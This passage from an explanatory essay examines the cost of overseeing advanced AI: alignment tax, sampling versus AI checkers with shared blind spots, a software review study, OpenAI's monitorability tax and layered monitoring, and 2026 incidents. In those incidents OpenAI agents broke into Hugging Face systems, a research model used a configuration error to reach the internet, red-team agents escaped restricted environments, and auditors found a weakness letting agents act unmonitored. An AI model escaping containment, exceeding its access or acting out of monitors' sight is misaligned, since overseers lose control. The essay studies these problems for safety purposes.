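She would still need to decide whether the craving or the plan counts as what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without an added assumption. This applies to a description of a brain too. But an overseer is better placed than her AI to add this assumption. The AI may be wrong about her if it decides that her plan to stay healthy is what she really wants, whereas it is harder to say what she could be wrong about if she decides this herself, knowing all the facts.

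A modest version of this oversight is possible today. Engineers can ask an overseer the same question in different words or on another day, and compare her answers with each other and with those of other overseers. If the answers agree, the engineers can train an AI on them with more confidence, though this would not reveal a bias that all the overseers share. If the answers differ, the engineers have found either an error or a conflict, and can ask the overseers to think about it before an AI learns to exploit it.

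## What such oversight would cost in a competitive world

An overseer who studies her AI and herself this thoroughly will need a long time, and other developers may not wait for her. Shah and Vaniver agreed that the scheme would take too many resources to be competitive. They left open how much a solution is worth if hardly anyone has the resources to use it.

### Slower to build or weaker to use

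Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry it out without losing its whole lead. A proposal that adds five years to training fails this test, even if the resulting AI matches its rivals. A proposal is performance competitive if the resulting AI can do the work that people want advanced AI to do, which rules out an AI that is cheap to train but needs a week to answer each question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but calls the first part implementation competitiveness.

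The alignment tax is the extra cost, or the lost performance, of making a system aligned. Vaniver described it as the opposite of competitiveness.

Suppose the leading developer could finish a powerful AI in 10 months without any safety work, and its closest rival in 13. A tax of 20% on development time delays the leader to 12 months, and it still finishes first. A tax of 50% delays it to 15 months, so a rival that pays no tax finishes two months earlier. The leader stays ahead only if

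tT < L,

where T is the time it would need without the tax, t is the tax rate and L is its lead. If being first matters enough to the leader, it may not use the safer method even if its own engineers agree that the method works.

Hubinger therefore judges proposals on competitiveness as well as safety. He considers doing nothing quite safe, because it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but also unacceptable, because it doesn't change what would have happened anyway. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his dialogue with Shah, where he calls an AI "strategically isomorphic to a rock" if its plans are too weak to have great consequences when carried out. He expects some careless developer to destroy the world unless somebody uses a powerful AI to prevent it first, so on his view a safe AI that arrives second may be useless.

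Some safety work pays for itself, because customers don't want an AI that ignores their instructions. But customers reward only the alignment they can see. They have no reason to pay more for protection against a failure none of them has experienced, particularly if the harm would be spread across everybody.

### Reflection on every action

Vaniver pictured the overseers setting up "a whole Great Reflection to evaluate every action the AI takes", and thought this would probably not be competitive. If ten people reflected on each action for a month, they would spend about 1,600 hours on it, so an AI that took a thousand actions a day would keep 200,000 people busy full time. Some single actions would be too large for ten people to check in a month. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that sends megabytes of instructions to tiny machines that lay trillions of atoms in place, where "no human could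 possibly check what all those instructions were supposed to do".

This picture is somewhat unfair to Shah, whose overseers would understand and rebuild each AI system just once. If they spent a million hours on it and the AI then took a billion actions, that would be 3.6 seconds of human work per action. Reflecting on every action would make an AI uncompetitive in performance, because its decisions would arrive too late to be useful. Shah's version would be uncompetitive mostly in training, since the rebuilt AI might be as fast and capable as any other unless the overseers had to remove some of its abilities to make it safe.

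Vaniver also raised an objection about inner alignment, though he didn't find it very compelling. He thought that training AIs and discarding those that fail inspection would not be competitive.

His story about stolen code doesn't require oversight to fail. The overseers see that the plan is terrible, but the thieves run it for a group of people who consider it "good enough", at least for themselves. In Shah and Yudkowsky's dialogue, Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky earlier in the same series, said he thought plenty of people would be willing to use AI in ways that could destroy the world.

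Shah wanted to ignore theft, and his definition allows this, because an AI that gives thieves the plan they want has still done what its users intend. But theft is hard to separate from the tax, because slow oversight gives thieves more time. If the chance of a theft is 1% a month, it reaches about 11% over a one-year inspection and 45% over a five-year one. The overseers could reduce the monthly chance with better security, but that would add to the tax.

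### What the claim is worth without a price

Anyone with enough computing power can read a message encrypted with a 128-bit key by trying every key. At a trillion keys a second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years, and the message is safe only because the search is so long. A critic of Shah can make the same argument about oversight. If the only difficulty that matters is overseeing AI in time and with an acceptable amount of resources, a claim that ignores those limits assumes the difficulty away instead of solving it.

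Shah could answer that the claim is about where the technical difficulty lies. If overseers with unlimited resources still could not make an AI safe, developing oversight that needs fewer resources would be a waste of effort, and researchers should look for another approach. If they could, the remaining task is to approximate their oversight with fewer resources. Researchers on debate have worked in this order, starting with debaters who had unlimited computing power and reducing the requirement later.

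The cost of oversight doesn't matter to Shah's dispute with people who think no oversight could ever work, but a company deciding what to build next year needs to know it first. Vaniver's list of what remains after "enough oversight" includes working out what people want, coordinating, and building the system competitively, and the last could easily be the hardest.

The claim is stronger than saying that switching every AI off would be safe, because Shah's overseers end up with an AI that works. How much stronger depends on whether approximations of their oversight that take fewer resources keep most of its benefit.

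### Making the overseer cheaper

One approach is to use slow oversight only during training. A team might spend 1,000 hours on each of 2,000 judgements, two million hours in all, and engineers could then train a model to imitate the team and give similar judgements in seconds. Amplification works this way. Hubinger notes that people needn't answer every training question. The model can answer in the person's place a fixed share of the time, or more often when it is confident, although nobody would then see its confident mistakes.

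Hubinger combines this with inspections at intervals. Each time the model gets a new target to imitate, a person working with the previous version examines the model for deception and other dangerous behaviour. This overseer is always at least as strong as the target. But the model may learn to do what the target does with much less computation, which Hubinger says it must do to be competitive in training. Doing so could make the model stronger than the target, which weakens the guarantee that the overseer is stronger than the model.

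The overseers can also inspect a random sample of what the AI does, or let other AIs do most of the checking. An example with invented figures helps compare these options. An AI company's agents make 50,000 changes to its software every day, five of them harmful. A careful human review of one change takes half an hour and never misses anything. The company has 100 reviewers, each of whom can review for six hours a day.

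| Arrangement | Human hours per day | Harmful changes missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 25,000 | 0 |
| People review a random sample | 600 | 4.9 |
| An AI screens everything, people review what it flags | 252 | 0.5 |
| The same, but the AI checker flags none of the harmful changes | 250 | 5 |

Reviewing everything would take more than 4,000 people. The 100 reviewers can cover 2.4% of the changes. If a bad habit shows up in k changes and they sample a share s, the chance that they see it at least once is

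1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If people review a random 2.4% of an AI's changes, they have a 91% chance of seeing at least one example of a habit that appears in 100 changes, but only a 2.4% chance of seeing a single harmful change. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn what an AI usually does, but it gives little protection against harm that takes only one change.

In the third row, the AI checker catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It does much better than sampling and uses less than half the human time. In the last row, the checker has the same blind spot as the agents, or the same bad goal. The reviewers spend almost as many hours as in the third row, all of them on harmless changes. They could use the 350 hours left over to sample what the checker passed, but they would find a harmful change only about once every two weeks.

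Shared blind spots are a problem for AI checkers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts that a human panel criticised but only 46% of its specific criticisms. They also made useful points that no human had raised, and about 82% of these were correct. An AI reviewer therefore adds most to a panel that still includes people, and a second or third AI adds less.

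### Whether the checkers can keep up

In a forum discussion in 2025, an optimist about alignment argued that oversight can keep pace because the labour available for it grows with the AI's abilities. As AI systems do more work, people find that work harder to evaluate, but the systems also do more of the evaluating. People would need to align only the first generation, systems that can be trusted with research projects lasting about a year. Each generation would then align a slightly more capable one, so no AI would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

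A critic replied that the chain must start with a trustworthy AI and nobody has one. People may mistake an AI that is not yet dangerous for one that is aligned. The critic also calculated that if alignment had a 98% chance of surviving each step, it would have an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and about a 50% chance of surviving 34. The optimist could answer that the chance at each step need not stay fixed, since each generation can put more labour into checking its successor than the last one did. But if an early generation has a hidden bad goal, more labour from it makes things worse.

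The two also disagreed about whether solving one problem prepares a system for the next. The critic gave the example of an overseer that can reliably tell when a model is making up an answer. This is useful, but it helps little with a model that flatters its users. Computer security may be a fair comparison. Engineers fix holes all the time, but the number of holes does not fall towards zero, because other engineers keep adding features that contain new ones. The optimist thought such arguments too messy to justify confidence in either direction. That seems reasonable, but a developer who relies on the chain needs evidence that it will hold.

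### Software reviewers who fell behind

Programming already gives some idea of what people do when machines produce more than they have time to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completes. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company put no limit on engineers' use of AI tools.

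He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimated AI's effect by comparing each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising as developers used the tools more. The company reached its goal in the tenth month, and by then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

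The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

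The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment. If the shares and totals are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Each person did about as much careful reviewing as before, and the extra output did not get careful human review.

The data showed no sign of damage. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that automated review is good enough for ordinary faults. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The review figures are also simple trends at one company, without the comparison group used to estimate output.

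The reviewers in this study were looking for bugs, not trying to oversee an AI that might have a bad goal. The study is relevant to Shah's scheme because the company kept its review process in name but let most of the added work bypass human judgement, while its chosen measure of success went up. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without a human. An AI developer under competitive pressure would have to keep to such rules even when they slowed it down.

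### The price of readable reasoning

Oversight costs less if the AI's reasoning is easy to read, but keeping it readable has costs too, which OpenAI measured in its 2025 study of monitorability. Larger models do more computation for each word, so they can do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute differed by up to about a hundredfold, gave them all further training on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning.

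OpenAI found that a developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is about as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. For example, a model a fifth of the size that writes ten times as much text needs roughly twice the compute. If the developer gave that extra compute to the large model instead, the large model would do slightly better on the tests. OpenAI calls this sacrifice the "monitorability tax" and says the developer loses a little capability in exchange for reasoning that is much easier to monitor.

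The estimate is rough. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend. The company tested capability only on tasks similar to those in training, and it left out the time users spend waiting for a model that writes ten times as much. OpenAI wrote that developers may have to accept such a tax as models improve and people use them for higher-stakes work.

Somebody also has to read the reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system much like the third row of the invented example. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute and look at the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, human teams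 are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring requires roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. A leading developer can evidently sustain a 20% overhead. But the monitoring looks only for certain kinds of dangerous behaviour, which is far less than knowing everything the model knows, so 20% is only a lower limit on the overhead of Shah's oversight.

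### Slowing down together

Vaniver remarked that more coordination can make up for a higher alignment tax, and a lower tax for less coordination. In the example of the two developers, a 50% tax makes the leader lose its place because the tax slows only the leader. If it slows both, the leader finishes in 15 months and the rival in 19.5, and the leader's advantage grows from 3 months to 4.5. Developers could accept even a very high tax if an agreement bound all of them. Without one, each developer can do roughly as much safety work as its lead allows.

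Shah said he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky partly because he expected "some coordination to not do the most risky things". That modest expectation might cover an agreement not to release a system that has just failed its tests, but hardly one to wait years while overseers work out how each system thinks.

Tighter security slowed OpenAI's research in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In August, OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold and the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing needed just to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4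 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

The August pause was OpenAI's own decision, and its competitors did not join it. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. It may have been right about its own systems, since the pause was a response to an incident at OpenAI. But a company that pauses loses that much time to any rival that keeps working.

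OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

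These pauses suggest that competition doesn't make all delay impossible, but they are weak evidence that developers would accept the delay Shah's scheme needs. Both were short and followed an embarrassing failure, and OpenAI used them mainly to strengthen containment and monitoring. A developer with a three-month lead can pause for 11 days or two weeks and stay ahead. It would lose that lead if it paused for the years it might take to fully understand its model, unless its rivals stopped too.

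Rivals would stop only if they could check that the others had stopped. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a small example of outside checking. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on October 22.
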